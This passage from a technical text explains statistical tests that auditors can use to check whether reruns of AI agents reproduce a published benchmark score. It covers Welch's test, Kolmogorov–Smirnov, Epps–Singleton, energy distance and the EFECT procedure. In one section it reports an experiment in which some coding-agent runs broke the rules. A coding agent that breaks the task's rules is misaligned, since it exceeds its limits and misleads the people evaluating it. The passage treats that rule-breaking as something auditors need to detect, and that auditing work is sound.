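If a paper reports only a single score, an auditor can test whether that score is an outlier among the reruns. If the reported run and the reruns are exchangeable, the reported score is equally likely to take any rank among them. With 19 reruns, it has a 1/20 chance of being the highest, so a reported score above all 19 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The auditor needs fewer reruns if the scores can be assumed to be normally distributed. With ten reruns and a standard deviation of 1.5 points among them, the reported score must lie at least 3.6 points from their average for a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

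Both methods require the reported number to be the score of a single run that the developer did not select for its result. If the developer ran the agent five times and published the best score, that score would beat all 19 reruns of the same agent with probability 5/24, or 21%. An average of several runs is not exchangeable with single reruns either, because it varies less.

**A mean and standard deviation** permit Welch's test only if the report also gives the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues say papers on AI agents do this too rarely. The report must also make clear whether the figure after "±" is a standard deviation or a standard error. For ten runs, the standard deviation is about 3.2 times the standard error.

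Some reports also give the lowest and highest scores. If a test accepts only reruns that fall between them, it will reject a single rerun of an unchanged agent up to 2/11 of the time, or 18%, when the report covers ten runs.

A mean and standard deviation are not enough to test the whole distribution. Suppose two developers each run an agent ten times on 500 tasks. Agent A solves 166 tasks in five runs and 178 in the other five. Agent B solves 174 tasks in nine runs and 154 in the tenth. Both average 172 tasks with a standard deviation of 6.3, so both developers would publish 34.4% ± 1.3.

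Now suppose an auditor's ten reruns score exactly like agent B's runs. If the published summary describes agent B, the match is perfect. If it describes agent A, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with reshuffled labels gives a p-value of 0.042 and rejects the null hypothesis. The summary is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell which result is right. (Ties matter a great deal here. The usual p-value for the same D, which ignores them, is 0.17.)

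**Per-run scores.** With a list of every run's score, an auditor can use all the tests in this section, including permutation tests with any statistic. The auditor can also check the premises, for example by comparing early runs with late ones if the list gives dates. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also published every program their agents delivered, so anyone can rescore the runs or apply a different exclusion rule.

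**Per-item outcomes for every run.** These also permit the item-by-item comparisons and the more precise estimate of σ described earlier. Each outcome must be labeled with its run. If a file records only that an agent solved a task in seven of ten runs, readers can estimate that task's solve probability, but they can't reconstruct the run totals or see that one run went badly across many tasks.

### Choosing which differences to look for

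The two invented examples give very different rankings of the tests. All the p-values below except Welch's come from listing every reshuffle.

| Test | Four runs against four, averages 1.4 points apart | Agent A against agent B, ten runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Mann–Whitney | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Anderson–Darling | 0.11 | 0.01 |

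Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling do well in both columns, but Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that any test has high power against only a limited number of unrelated kinds of difference. His proof is for comparing one sample with a known distribution, but two-sample problems with large samples lead to the same mathematical model.

The proof limits how far a test's power can exceed its false alarm rate α across many kinds of difference. The squares of these excesses, summed over all unrelated kinds of difference, can't exceed α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1), where K measures how large the differences are relative to chance variation. At K = 1.96, a test designed for one particular difference would detect it about half the time. With α = 0.05, the limit is then about 2.2. A general test that matches the specialised test on one kind of difference adds 0.45²,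 or about 0.2, to the sum, so it can do this for at most ten kinds. Collecting more runs makes smaller differences detectable, but the same limit applies to those.

Common tests have good power against a much narrower range of differences than this limit allows. Janssen notes that Kolmogorov–Smirnov, despite its reputation as a general test, is most sensitive to shifts in the median. *Comparison of different goodness-of-fit tests*, written for physicists, found that no test it tried was best against every distortion of the data. The Epps–Singleton test and energy distance, which the next section covers, are also more sensitive to some differences than to others.

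Before collecting reruns, an auditor should therefore decide which failures matter. Running all five tests and reporting the smallest p-value would raise the false alarm rate. A model served in a degraded state usually scores lower on average, so Welch's test or Mann–Whitney is a sensible way to detect it.

Occasional collapses are harder to detect. The auditor could count the runs on each side that score below a threshold such as 31%, then run a permutation test on the difference between the counts. With ten runs per side, four collapses against none give a p-value of 0.087, and five against none give 0.033. An agent that collapses in one run out of ten would produce five or more collapses in only about one in 600 sets of ten runs.

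## Tests that compare characteristic functions

The tests in the previous section compare averages, ranks or cumulative distributions. Another family compares characteristic functions, which describe a distribution through cosines and sines. The characteristic function of a random score X is

φ(t) = E[e^(itX)] = E[cos(tX)] + i·E[sin(tX)],

where E stands for the average over the distribution, i is the square root of −1, and the frequency t can be any real number. Two distributions are equal exactly when their characteristic functions are equal at every t, so a test of F = G can compare φ₁ with φ₂ instead.

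The empirical characteristic function (ECF) takes the same average over the n scores in a sample:

φ̂(t) = (e^(itx₁) + e^(itx₂) + … + e^(itxₙ)) / n.

In *A Review of Testing Procedures Based on the Empirical Characteristic Function*, Meintanis (2016) traces the function's definition to a 1946 textbook by Harald Cramér and its first use in a test to a 1972 paper by C. R. Heathcote.

Goerg and Kaiser credit the statistician T. W. Epps with a simple picture of the formula. Wrapping the score axis around a circle of radius 1 puts each score x at the angle tx, where the frequency t determines how tightly the axis winds. The ECF is the centre of mass of equal weights placed at the scores' positions on the circle.

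Suppose three runs score 33%, 34% and 36%, and the frequency is 30 degrees per percentage point, so 12 points make a full turn. The scores correspond to angles of 990, 1,020 and 1,080 degrees, which are equivalent to 270, 300 and 0 degrees. Their cosines are 0, 0.5 and 1, which average 0.5. Their sines are −1, −0.866 and 0, which average −0.622. The ECF at this frequency is therefore 0.5 − 0.622i, a point 0.80 from the centre of the circle.

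Three other runs, scoring 32%, 34% and 37%, have the same average as the first three but a wider spread. Their ECF is 0.289 − 0.411i, only 0.50 from the centre, because weights spread around a circle partly balance each other. The distance between the two ECFs is 0.30. Raising every score in a sample by the same amount rotates the ECF without changing its distance from the centre. The ECF's direction therefore reflects the location of the scores, and its distance from the centre reflects their spread. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that distance is e^(−σ²t²/2).

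For a single pass/fail outcome, comparing characteristic functions is equivalent to comparing pass rates. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its characteristic function is 1 − p + pe^(it). Two such functions with success probabilities p and q differ by (p − q)(e^(it) − 1), which is the difference in probabilities times a number that depends only on the frequency t. No choice of frequencies can reveal any other difference, because the success probability determines the whole distribution.

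If a benchmark has N items and outcomes on different items are independent, the characteristic function of a whole run's score is the product of one factor, 1 − pᵢ + pᵢe^(it/N), for each item, where pᵢ is the probability that the model solves that item. The order of the factors doesn't matter, so these tests can't detect a model update that swaps solve probabilities between items either.

### The Epps–Singleton test

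T. W. Epps and K. J. Singleton published the best-known two-sample test of this kind in 1986. It compares ECFs at two frequencies. Goerg and Kaiser set out the procedure, which has five steps:

1. Pool the scores from both samples and find the semi-interquartile range σ̂, which is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Set t₁ = 0.4/σ̂ and t₂ = 0.8/σ̂.
2. Turn each score x into four numbers, g(x) = (cos t₁x, sin t₁x, cos t₂x, sin t₂x).
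3. Average these four numbers within each sample, and subtract one set of averages from the other to get a difference vector G.
4. Calculate the 4 × 4 covariance matrix of g(x) within each sample, S₁ and S₂, dividing by the sample sizes n₁ and n₂. With N = n₁ + n₂, combine them as Ω̂ = (N/n₁)S₁ + (N/n₂)S₂.
5. Calculate W = N·GᵀΩ̂⁺G, where Ω̂⁺ is the generalised inverse of Ω̂, which exists even when the ordinary inverse does not.

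The first step makes the result independent of units, so it is the same whether scores are given as percentages or as numbers of solved tasks. The last step measures each difference relative to its chance variation and allows for correlations among the four numbers. In large samples from the same distribution, W follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, provided Ω̂ has full rank. The p-value is e^(−W/2)(1 + W/2), which falls below 0.05 when W exceeds 9.49.

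In small samples W tends to be too large. When both samples have fewer than 25 observations, the tester multiplies W by

C = 1 / [1 + N^(−0.45) + 10.1(n₁^(−1.7) + n₂^(−1.7))].

With ten runs per side, the correction factor C is 0.601. Epps and Singleton fitted the formula for C to simulations, and the correction applies only when both sides have fewer than 25 runs. With 24 runs per side C is 0.79, but adding one run to either side removes the correction. An auditor who compares ten reported runs with 25 reruns therefore gets no correction, although the formula would have given 0.69, so the test may raise too many false alarms.

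Epps and Singleton also chose 0.4 and 0.8 through simulations. They tried the test on 30 samples from nine families of distributions, including the normal, uniform, Poisson and binomial, and these two frequencies performed best overall. For a normal distribution with the DeepSWE-preview agent's σ of 1.5 points, σ̂ is about 1.0 point. A full turn of the circle then takes about 16 points at the lower frequency and 8 at the higher one, so ordinary runs stay within a fraction of a turn.

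### A worked example with ten observations per side

Goerg and Kaiser work through an example from the original paper. In a 1968 psychology study, 20 people tried to increase their salivation at one light signal and decrease it at another. Ten heard a tone for every drop, and the other ten had no such feedback. Each person's score is the average number of drops after an "increase" signal minus the average after a "decrease" signal.

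| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Feedback | −1.15, −0.15, 2.48, 3.25, 3.71, 4.29, 5.00, 7.74, 8.38, 8.60 |
| Control | −0.94, −0.37, −0.35, 0.35, 0.46, 0.73, 1.73, 2.55, 2.69, 12.07 |

The semi-interquartile range of the pooled scores is 2.05, so the frequencies are 0.195 and 0.390 radians per drop. The averages of the four numbers are:

| | cos t₁x | sin t₁x | cos t₂x | sin t₂x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
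| Feedback | 0.553 | 0.603 | −0.055 | 0.398 |
| Control | 0.794 | 0.199 | 0.767 | 0.129 |
| Difference | −0.241 | 0.403 | −0.822 | 0.269 |

The largest difference is in the cosine at the higher frequency. Nine of the ten control scores are close to zero, so their angles are near zero, where the cosine is 1. The feedback scores spread over about half the circle, and their cosines nearly cancel. Combining the four differences gives W = 25.2. The small-sample correction reduces this to 15.14, which gives a p-value of 0.0044.

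The same data give a p-value of 0.16 with Welch's t-test and about 0.09 with Mann–Whitney. Goerg and Kaiser report 0.055 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov, using a large-sample approximation. Their software also prints 0.035 in a column labelled "Exact", but checking all 184,756 ways to split the 20 scores into two groups of 10 gives 0.052. Epps–Singleton gives by far the smallest p-value, although one dataset can't show that it has more power in general. Without the correction, its p-value would be about 0.00005, nearly a hundred times smaller.

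A permutation test based on W avoids this dependence, because it needs neither the correction nor the chi-squared distribution.

The original paper printed the semi-interquartile range in this example as 1.95, which Goerg and Kaiser identify as an error. SciPy's results also differ slightly, which a comment in its test code attributes to different rules for calculating percentiles. Its default rule gives a semi-interquartile range of 2.12 instead of 2.05. The effect is small here, but an auditor who reports a p-value close to the threshold should name the program that produced it.

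The play-money experiment from the previous section gives a less clear result. Epps–Singleton gives a p-value of 0.064, compared with 0.39 for Mann–Whitney, because it also responds to the difference in spread. Goerg and Kaiser call the difference significant, but the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### When many runs have the same score

Epps–Singleton does not assume continuous data, so a few ties do no harm, but large numbers of them can disable the test.

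The scaling fails if the 25th and 75th percentiles of the pooled scores are equal, which can happen when about half of the scores coincide. The semi-interquartile range is then zero and the frequencies are infinite. The SciPy code divides by the range without checking whether it is zero, so it can't produce a usable p-value. This could easily happen on a 30-problem mathematics benchmark if a strong model solves 28 problems in most runs. It could also happen with agent B from the previous section, which solved 174 tasks in nine runs and 154 in the tenth. If ten reruns matched those scores exactly, 18 of the 20 pooled scores would be 174, and the test couldn't produce a usable p-value despite the perfect match.

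A less obvious failure occurs when each sample contains only a few distinct scores. Suppose the auditor compares agent B with agent A, which solved 166 tasks in five runs and 178 in the other five. The semi-interquartile range is now 4.5 tasks, so the scaling works. But each agent's scores take only two values, so Ω̂ has rank two instead of four. The generalised inverse ignores the directions in which neither sample varies, and about a quarter of the squared difference between the ECFs lies in those directions. The corrected statistic is 0.75 with two degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.69. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with reshuffled labels gave a p-value of 0.04 for the same scores.

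SciPy warns in this case that the test "might not be consistent". The warning lists a bad choice of frequencies as the cause, but the actual cause here is the lack of distinct scores. Real run-level scores on a 500-item benchmark usually take enough distinct values to avoid the problem.

Applying the test to individual pass/fail outcomes reduces the rank to one. W then equals the square of the statistic from the ordinary test for two percentages that estimates each sample's variance separately. Running Epps–Singleton on thousands of pooled item outcomes therefore adds no information about the shape of the score distribution, and it still treats differences in item difficulty as chance variation, the fault described earlier. The test doesn't run if the pooled success rate is below 25% or above 75%, because the 25th and 75th percentiles are then both 0 or both 1.

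SciPy's documentation recommends Epps–Singleton for discrete data, and for continuous data with at least 25 observations per sample. For smaller continuous samples, it recommends Anderson–Darling. Scores on a 500-item benchmark are discrete, but they have so many possible values that the advice for continuous data seems more appropriate. Most comparisons of AI runs would then have fewer than the recommended 25 runs per sample. SciPy's Epps–Singleton function requires at least five.

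### Using every frequency

Instead of choosing two frequencies, a test can add up the squared difference between the ECFs over all of them:

D = ∫ |φ̂₁(t) − φ̂₂(t)|² w(t) dt.

The weight function w(t) determines how much each frequency counts. Meintanis explains its effect through moments, which are the averages of X, X², X³ and so on. Near t = 0, a characteristic function depends mostly on the first few moments. With a weight concentrated near zero, the test therefore compares mainly averages and spreads, while a weight that extends to higher frequencies adds finer details of the shape. A weight that is too narrow discards information, but one that is too broad makes the calculation unstable because the difference between two ECFs does not shrink to zero at high frequencies.

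The tester doesn't need to calculate the integral numerically. The squared difference between two ECFs expands into averages of cos(t(x − y)) over pairs of scores x and y. Multiplying by w(t) and integrating turns each cosine into a function k(x − y), the kernel, which measures how similar two scores are. The integral then becomes

D = (average k between reported runs) + (average k between reruns) − 2 × (average k between a reported run and a rerun).

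If the two samples come from different distributions, scores tend to be more similar within samples than across them, and D is large. A bell-shaped weight gives a bell-shaped kernel, in which similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two scores move apart.

Machine learning researchers call this quantity the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They usually define the MMD as the largest gap between the two distributions' averages of a function, taken over a set of smooth functions fixed by the kernel. The two definitions agree for any kernel that depends only on the difference between scores.

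Energy distance is a close relative that needs no choice of kernel width. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, define its square as

D² = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are two independent scores from one distribution, and Y and Y′ are two from the other. The name comes from an analogy with gravitational potential energy. For single numbers such as benchmark scores, D² equals twice the integrated squared gap between the cumulative distributions, 2∫(F(x) − G(x))² dx. It also equals the integral of |φ₁(t) − φ₂(t)|²/(πt²), so it is an ECF comparison that gives most weight to low frequencies.

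For example, the scores of a random run of agent A and a random run of agent B differ by 7.2 tasks on average. Two random draws from A's ten scores differ by 6 tasks on average, and two from B's differ by 3.6. So D² is 2 × 7.2 − 6 − 3.6 = 4.8 tasks.

The cumulative distributions give the same answer. The gap between them is 0.1 from 154 to 166 tasks, 0.4 from 166 to 174, and 0.5 from 174 to 178. The integrated squared gap is 0.01 × 12 + 0.16 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.4, and twice that is 4.8. (The energy distance function in SciPy returns the square root, about 2.2, and does not calculate a p-value.)

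The chance distribution of the statistic depends on the unknown distribution of the scores, so Rizzo and Székely use a permutation test. For agents A and B, 3,526 of the 184,756 possible divisions give an energy distance at least as large as the observed one, a p-value of 0.02. Epps–Singleton misses this difference. In the previous section's other example, with four runs per side and averages 1.4 points apart, Epps–Singleton can't run, but energy distance gives a p-value of 0.11, the same as Mann–Whitney and Cramér–von Mises.

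Energy distance resembles the Cramér–von Mises test, but that test measures the gap between the two cumulative distributions only at observed scores, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Energy distance also depends on how far apart the scores are. If agent B's bad run had solved 54 tasks instead of 154, the Cramér–von Mises statistic would be the same, but the squared energy distance would rise from 4.8 to 6.8 tasks.

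In *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved that energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel. They also found that other kernels from the same family can give more powerful tests. Replacing the distance |x − y| with |x − y|^α, for some α between 0 and 2, gives such kernels. At α = 2 the statistic depends only on the means, so with α just below 2 the test is mostly sensitive to shifts in the mean.

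Choosing the best kernel requires some idea of how the two score distributions are likely to differ. Researchers often set aside part of the data to make this choice, but ten runs per side are too few to split. An auditor with few runs and no specific failure in mind can use energy distance with α = 1, which has no settings to adjust after seeing the results.

Energy distance and MMD also work when each run produces several numbers. An auditor could compare the joint distribution of score, cost and running time, and detect a change in how cost relates to score even if neither changed on its own. The auditor would first have to put the measures on comparable scales, or the one with the largest numbers would dominate the distances.

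### Whether a few frequencies can miss a difference

A test is consistent if its power approaches 100% as the number of observations grows, whatever the difference between the two distributions. Permutation tests that use energy distance are consistent when the averages in its definition are finite, which they always are for benchmark scores. Tests that compare characteristic functions at only a few frequencies are not always consistent. Chwialkowski, Ramdas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* that two different characteristic functions can be equal over a whole interval. If every chosen frequency falls inside that interval, the test cannot detect the difference, however many observations it uses.

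Choosing the frequencies at random does not solve the problem. Chwialkowski and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of random frequencies and any probability below 1, there are infinitely many distributions that the test will fail to tell apart with at least that probability. Their proof uses triangular characteristic functions, which equal 1 − w|t| when |t| is below 1/w and zero otherwise. Two of these functions with large but different values of w differ only in a narrow band around t = 0, which random frequencies will probably miss.

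Choi and Kim strengthened the objection in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024). A test might still have power when the characteristic functions are equal at the chosen frequencies, because the two samples could vary by different amounts. Choi and Kim constructed pairs of distributions that rule out this possibility too. Even with unlimited data, a permutation test with a fixed number of random frequencies rejects hardly more often for these pairs than it would for two identical distributions. Choi and Kim also showed that the test becomes consistent if the number of frequencies keeps growing with the sample size, however slowly.

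Neither proof applies to benchmark scores between 0 and 1. The distributions behind the triangular functions have tails that extend indefinitely and shrink so slowly that the distributions have no average. A bounded score can't behave like this. Its characteristic function has the power series

φ(t) = 1 + itm₁ + (it)²m₂/2! + (it)³m₃/3! + …,

where mₖ is the average of Xᵏ. If X lies between 0 and 1, so does every mₖ, and the factorials make the series converge at every t. Functions with such a series are analytic. The result also follows from a more general theorem by Laha and Lukacs, in *On distributions whose moments are majorated by the moments of a known distribution*. They proved that if no moment of a distribution exceeds the corresponding moment of a second distribution, and the second has an analytic characteristic function, then so does the first. The second distribution here can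 be a score that always equals 1, whose moments are all 1.

Bounded score distributions have analytic characteristic functions, and an analytic function that equals zero throughout an interval equals zero everywhere. So if φ₁ − φ₂ is zero throughout an interval, the two distributions are identical. If the distributions differ, their characteristic functions can coincide only at isolated frequencies, and a frequency drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being one of them. Chwialkowski and colleagues used the same property to repair their test. They smoothed the characteristic functions to make them analytic, which is unnecessary for bounded scores.

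However, a real difference can be too small at the chosen frequencies to detect with a practical number of runs. Agents A and B have the same average and spread, so their characteristic functions are close at low frequencies. Their ECFs are only 0.06 apart at the lower Epps–Singleton frequency, but 0.41 apart at the higher one.

Fixed frequencies can also land exactly on one of the isolated points where two different characteristic functions agree. The higher Epps–Singleton frequency is twice the lower one, so a score that moves by a full turn at the lower frequency moves by two full turns at the higher and returns to its starting point at both. Suppose the DeepSWE-preview agent's scores follow a bell curve with a σ of 1.5 points, and a fault lowers every tenth rerun by a fixed amount. With equal numbers of reported runs and reruns, the pooled semi-interquartile range is about 1.08 points,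 and a full turn at the lower frequency takes about 17 points. If the fault lowers scores by exactly a full turn, the faulty runs land in the same place on both circles as normal runs. The Epps–Singleton test would then miss the fault however many runs were made, even though scores of about 17% instead of 34% would be obvious in a list.

This is an unlikely coincidence, but a test that uses all frequencies avoids it. The main reason to use only a few is speed. The number of pairwise comparisons in an MMD grows with the square of the sample size, which matters for the large datasets that Choi and Kim have in mind. Twenty runs have only 190 pairs, so a laptop can calculate the energy distance for thousands of reshuffles in seconds.

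### Rare outcomes

Rare outcomes remain hard to detect even when a test uses all frequencies. Suppose a share ε of runs comes from an unusual distribution with characteristic function ψ, and the rest come from the usual one, with characteristic function φ. The mixture's characteristic function is (1 − ε)φ + εψ, which differs from φ by ε(ψ − φ). Both φ and ψ have absolute value at most 1, so they differ by at most 2, and the mixture differs from φ by at most 2ε at any frequency.

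In the flight-delay experiment with coding agents, 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%) broke the rules. If one team's runs included this share of rule-breaking runs and another's included none, but their scores were otherwise distributed alike, their characteristic functions would differ by at most 0.064. This limit holds however extreme the rule-breaking scores are, because a characteristic function maps each score to a point on the unit circle and then averages those points.

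Chance variation is larger than this. Each term in an ECF has length 1, so the average squared distance between an ECF from n runs and the true characteristic function is (1 − |φ(t)|²)/n. The average squared distance between the ECFs of two independent samples of n runs from the same distribution is twice that. Each of the experiment's pairings has 52 runs per side, so the typical distance is √(2/52), or about 0.2, at frequencies where φ is close to zero.

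The noise is smaller at lower frequencies. For a bell curve, it is about 0.11 and 0.17 at the two Epps–Singleton frequencies, still well above the largest possible effect of 0.064. At high frequencies, reducing the noise to 0.064 would take about 490 runs per side.

Energy distance takes account of how extreme a score is, but it squares the gap between the cumulative distributions, so a gap of ε = 3.2% becomes about 0.1%. A tail at a large distance L from the other scores adds about 2ε²L, or 0.002L, to the squared energy distance. Two samples of 52 runs drawn from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, have an average squared energy distance of about 0.043σ. The tail would have to lie about 21 standard deviations away to add that much.

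Counting unusual runs directly, as in the previous section, also needs more than 52 runs per team. If one team saw no rule-breaking in 52 runs, the other would need at least six cases in its own 52 for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. At a rate of 3.2%, the second team would expect only one or two cases, and the probability of six or more is under 1%. An auditor worried about rule-breaking will learn more from inspecting what the agent did in each run, since a single confirmed violation proves that the distribution includes rule-breaking runs.

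## EFECT: a procedure for reporting and checking stochastic results

Scientists who simulate random processes had to decide what counts as a reproduced result long before language models existed. Many of them use agent-based models, programs in which simulated individuals, such as animals or shoppers, follow simple rules with an element of chance. Fachada, Lopes and colleagues (2017) explain in *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* that modellers who want to check whether two versions of such a model produce equal distributions usually choose a few summary measures and compare them with a t-test, Mann–Whitney test or Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For example, one replication of a social model compared average levels of "civicness" over ten runs. Modellers choose different measures, and it is often unclear which ones matter.

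The Empirical Characteristic Function Equality Convergence Test (EFECT) replaces these choices with a fixed procedure. Sego and colleagues posted it in June 2024, and a later version is titled *EFECT: A Method to Quantify the Reproducibility of Stochastic Simulations*. The settings and results below come from the 2024 version, which covers biological models, an agent-based model and a Boolean network (a model whose parts are either on or off). Nobody seems to have published an application to AI evaluation, so the benchmark figures in this section are calculated from EFECT's formulas.

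### What the modeller and the curator do

EFECT divides the work between a modeller, who publishes a result, and a curator, who tries to reproduce it. For a benchmark score, these would be the developer and the auditor. The modeller begins with 2N runs and follows five steps:

1. Split the runs at random into two halves of N runs each.
2. Calculate each half's ECF at 100 evenly spaced frequencies between 0 and 6π/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the output.
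3. Find the largest distance between the two ECFs at any frequency. This is the EFECT error. If the simulation has several outputs, or records them at several times, take the largest distance over all of them.
4. Repeat with new random splits until the average error changes by less than 0.1%.
5. Stop if the average error plus three standard deviations is below 0.075. Otherwise, add runs and start again.

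An error of 0 means that the two ECFs are identical at every frequency checked, and the largest possible error is 2.

The modeller then publishes an "EFECT report" instead of the raw results. It contains the ECF values for one random half of the runs, the range of frequencies, the total number of runs, and the average and standard deviation of the error. It also lists the outputs and times, the distributions of any random inputs, and the number of significant figures.

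The curator writes a separate implementation of the model, generates the same total number of runs and splits them the same way. The curator then compares the ECF of one random half with the published ECF. If the error between them is close enough to the errors between halves of the curator's own sample, the curator declares the result reproduced.

### Results on simulations

Sego and colleagues tested how well EFECT detects a changed model. They used a simulation of viral infection in which one parameter varied randomly between runs, and scaled that parameter's mean and standard deviation up or down together.

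| Total runs | EFECT error between halves (mean ± standard deviation) | Smallest changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.534 ± 0.063 | 25% down, 50% up |
| 1,000 | 0.168 ± 0.019 | 5% down, 5% up |
| 10,000 | 0.0537 ± 0.0065 | 5% down, 1% up |

The changes are in the parameter, so they don't translate directly into changes in the output. A change counts as detected if the p-value was below 0.05, so the table doesn't show how often EFECT would detect a 1% change if someone repeated the experiment. EFECT was less sensitive when only the parameter's variance changed. The smallest variance changes it detected at 10,000 runs were a 25% decrease and a 50% increase.

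To test the full procedure, Sego and colleagues acted as both modeller and curator for another infection model, using different simulation software for each role. The modeller needed 10,120 runs to satisfy the stopping rule, with an error of 0.0537 ± 0.0065. The two halves of the curator's sample differed by 0.0535 ± 0.0066, and the comparison with the published ECF gave 0.0568, so the result counted as reproduced.

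They also applied EFECT to three implementations of an agent-based model of grass, sheep and wolves, written in NetLogo, MATLAB and Python. The error between halves of each implementation's runs kept falling as the number of runs rose to 20,000. The error between any two implementations levelled off, which means no two had the same distribution of results.

This experiment also shows that a program can pass the modeller's test and still be wrong. All three programs were "reproducible" in EFECT's sense, although at most one of them can match the original model's distribution. The test compares random halves of a single sample, which always come from the same source. Their ECFs therefore converge as runs are added, and any program eventually passes, even one with a bug. Passing shows only that there are enough runs to describe the program's output precisely.

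With 20,000 runs, a test can also detect differences too small to matter. *Cost hierarchies and the pattern of product cost cross-subsidization*, which replicates a simulation of how firms assign costs to products, avoids tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov for this reason. It instead compares the mean, standard deviation, skewness (lopsidedness) and kurtosis (heaviness of the tails). The value at which the error between two implementations levels off gives some idea of how different they are, but EFECT's verdict of "not reproduced" does not depend on whether that difference matters in practice.

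### How many runs a benchmark would need

The errors in the table fall by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, each time the number of runs rises tenfold. The error is therefore proportional to one over the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

The ECF's chance variation, described in the previous section, explains this rate. At high frequencies, the typical distance between two halves of N runs each is √(2/N). A typical distance of 0.05 therefore requires 800 runs in each half, or 1,600 in all.

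The EFECT error is larger than √(2/N) because it is the maximum over many frequencies, outputs and times. With 100 runs, each half has N = 50, so √(2/N) is 0.2, and the reported error of 0.534 is about 2.7 times as large. The ratio is almost the same at 1,000 and 10,000 runs.

When each benchmark run produces a single score, a large distance is less likely to arise by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve, the largest distance across EFECT's 100 frequencies averages roughly 1.85√(2/N), with a standard deviation of about 0.37√(2/N). The stopping rule would then require about 6,000 runs, or three million task attempts on a 500-item benchmark.

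AI researchers rarely make more than a few dozen runs. Even the unusually large flight-delay experiment had 52 runs per pairing. *AI4BayesCode* (2026), a system that writes statistical software from plain-language descriptions, generated five programs for each of 16 descriptions to measure how much the programs varied. If ten runs of an unchanged agent were split into two groups of five, the EFECT error between the groups would usually exceed 1.

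The stopping rule requires so many runs because 0.075 is a very strict standard for a benchmark score. If two bell curves have the same σ and their averages differ by a small amount d, the largest distance between their characteristic functions is about 0.61 × d/σ. The DeepSWE-preview agent has a σ of 1.5 points, so a distance of 0.075 corresponds to a difference of 0.19 points in the average, which is less than one task in 500.

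### The curator's decision rule

The curator needs to know how far the error can stray from its usual value by chance. Sego and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, under which no more than 1/k² of a quantity's values can lie k or more standard deviations from their average, whatever the distribution. Their version, from Kabán's (2012) *Non-parametric detection of meaningless distances in high dimensional data*, accounts for the tester having to estimate the average and standard deviation from data.

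When the curator makes many splits, the p-value is approximately (s/Δ)², with a maximum of 1, where s is the standard deviation of the errors from the curator's own splits and Δ is the distance between their average and the error from the comparison with the published ECF. The p-value falls below 0.05 only when Δ exceeds √20, or about 4.5, standard deviations. In the worked case, Δ was half a standard deviation, so the p-value was 1. Any error within one standard deviation of the average gives a p-value of 1, so this result is not especially strong evidence of a match.

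Chebyshev's inequality holds even for very strange distributions, so it is extremely conservative for ordinary ones. For a bell-shaped benchmark score, the rule rejects when the error exceeds about 3.5√(2/N), which would cause false alarms in fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons, instead of the nominal one in 20. A threshold of about 2.5√(2/N) would give the nominal rate. With its higher threshold, EFECT needs about twice as many runs to detect the same difference.

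EFECT also compares only half of each team's runs. This, the high threshold, and the use of a maximum give it very little power to detect the kind of fault an auditor is most likely to encounter. If a fault lowered the DeepSWE-preview agent's average by two points, EFECT would need roughly 85 runs per team to have an even chance of rejecting the null hypothesis, while Welch's t-test would need about six.

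With ten runs per team, EFECT can hardly reject anything. The rejection threshold is around 2, the largest value the error can take, so the curator could declare a result reproduced even if the reruns scored 20 points lower than the reported runs. The modeller's stopping rule guards against this, because ten runs would never satisfy it. An auditor who used the curator's test without the stopping rule would treat a lack of evidence as a successful reproduction.

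#### Errors that are too small

The rule counts distance from the average error in either direction, so an unusually good match can fail. At 10,000 runs, the average error between halves is 0.0537, with a standard deviation of 0.0065. Two identical ECFs would have an error of 0, which is about eight standard deviations below the average and gives a p-value under 0.02. The result would count as not reproduced, even though EFECT defines equality as an error of 0.

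Agent B from the earlier example solved 174 tasks in nine runs and 154 in the tenth. Every split into halves of five puts the bad run in one half, so the error is always 0.4 and the standard deviation of the errors is zero. Now suppose an auditor's ten reruns have exactly the same scores, and the auditor compares a random half of them with the developer's published half. Half the time, either both halves include a bad run or neither does, and the error is 0 instead of the expected 0.4. With 50 splits, the p-value is then about 0.02, so the auditor rejects the reruns even though their scores match the developer's exactly.

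A test of reproduction should reject only when the error is too large. A suspiciously small error might deserve investigation, since it could mean that someone copied the data, but that is a separate question from whether the result was reproduced.

#### Splits are not new runs

The smallest p-value the formula can produce is 1/(S + 1), where S is the number of splits. At 100 runs, Sego and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0196 for both a 25% decrease and a 50% increase in the parameter, which is 1/51, the minimum for 50 splits. With 19 splits or fewer, the rule could never reject at the 0.05 level, however different the two samples were.

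A tester can lower this minimum by splitting the same runs more times. Extra splits give a better estimate of how much random halves of this sample differ, but no new information about the system. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two equal halves, and all of them reuse the same ten scores. If the curator made all the runs on one day and one server, splitting them also can't show how much scores vary between days or servers.

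### The frequency range and the threshold

Sego and colleagues acknowledge that they chose several settings ad hoc. They picked the upper frequency limit of 6π/σ and the number of frequencies by inspecting results, and they don't formally recommend a value for either. Their preliminary tests suggest that a limit of 2π/σ with about 100 frequencies may be enough. They intend each research community to agree on its own threshold in place of 0.075, and they expect fields whose simulations require a lot of computation to choose more lenient ones.

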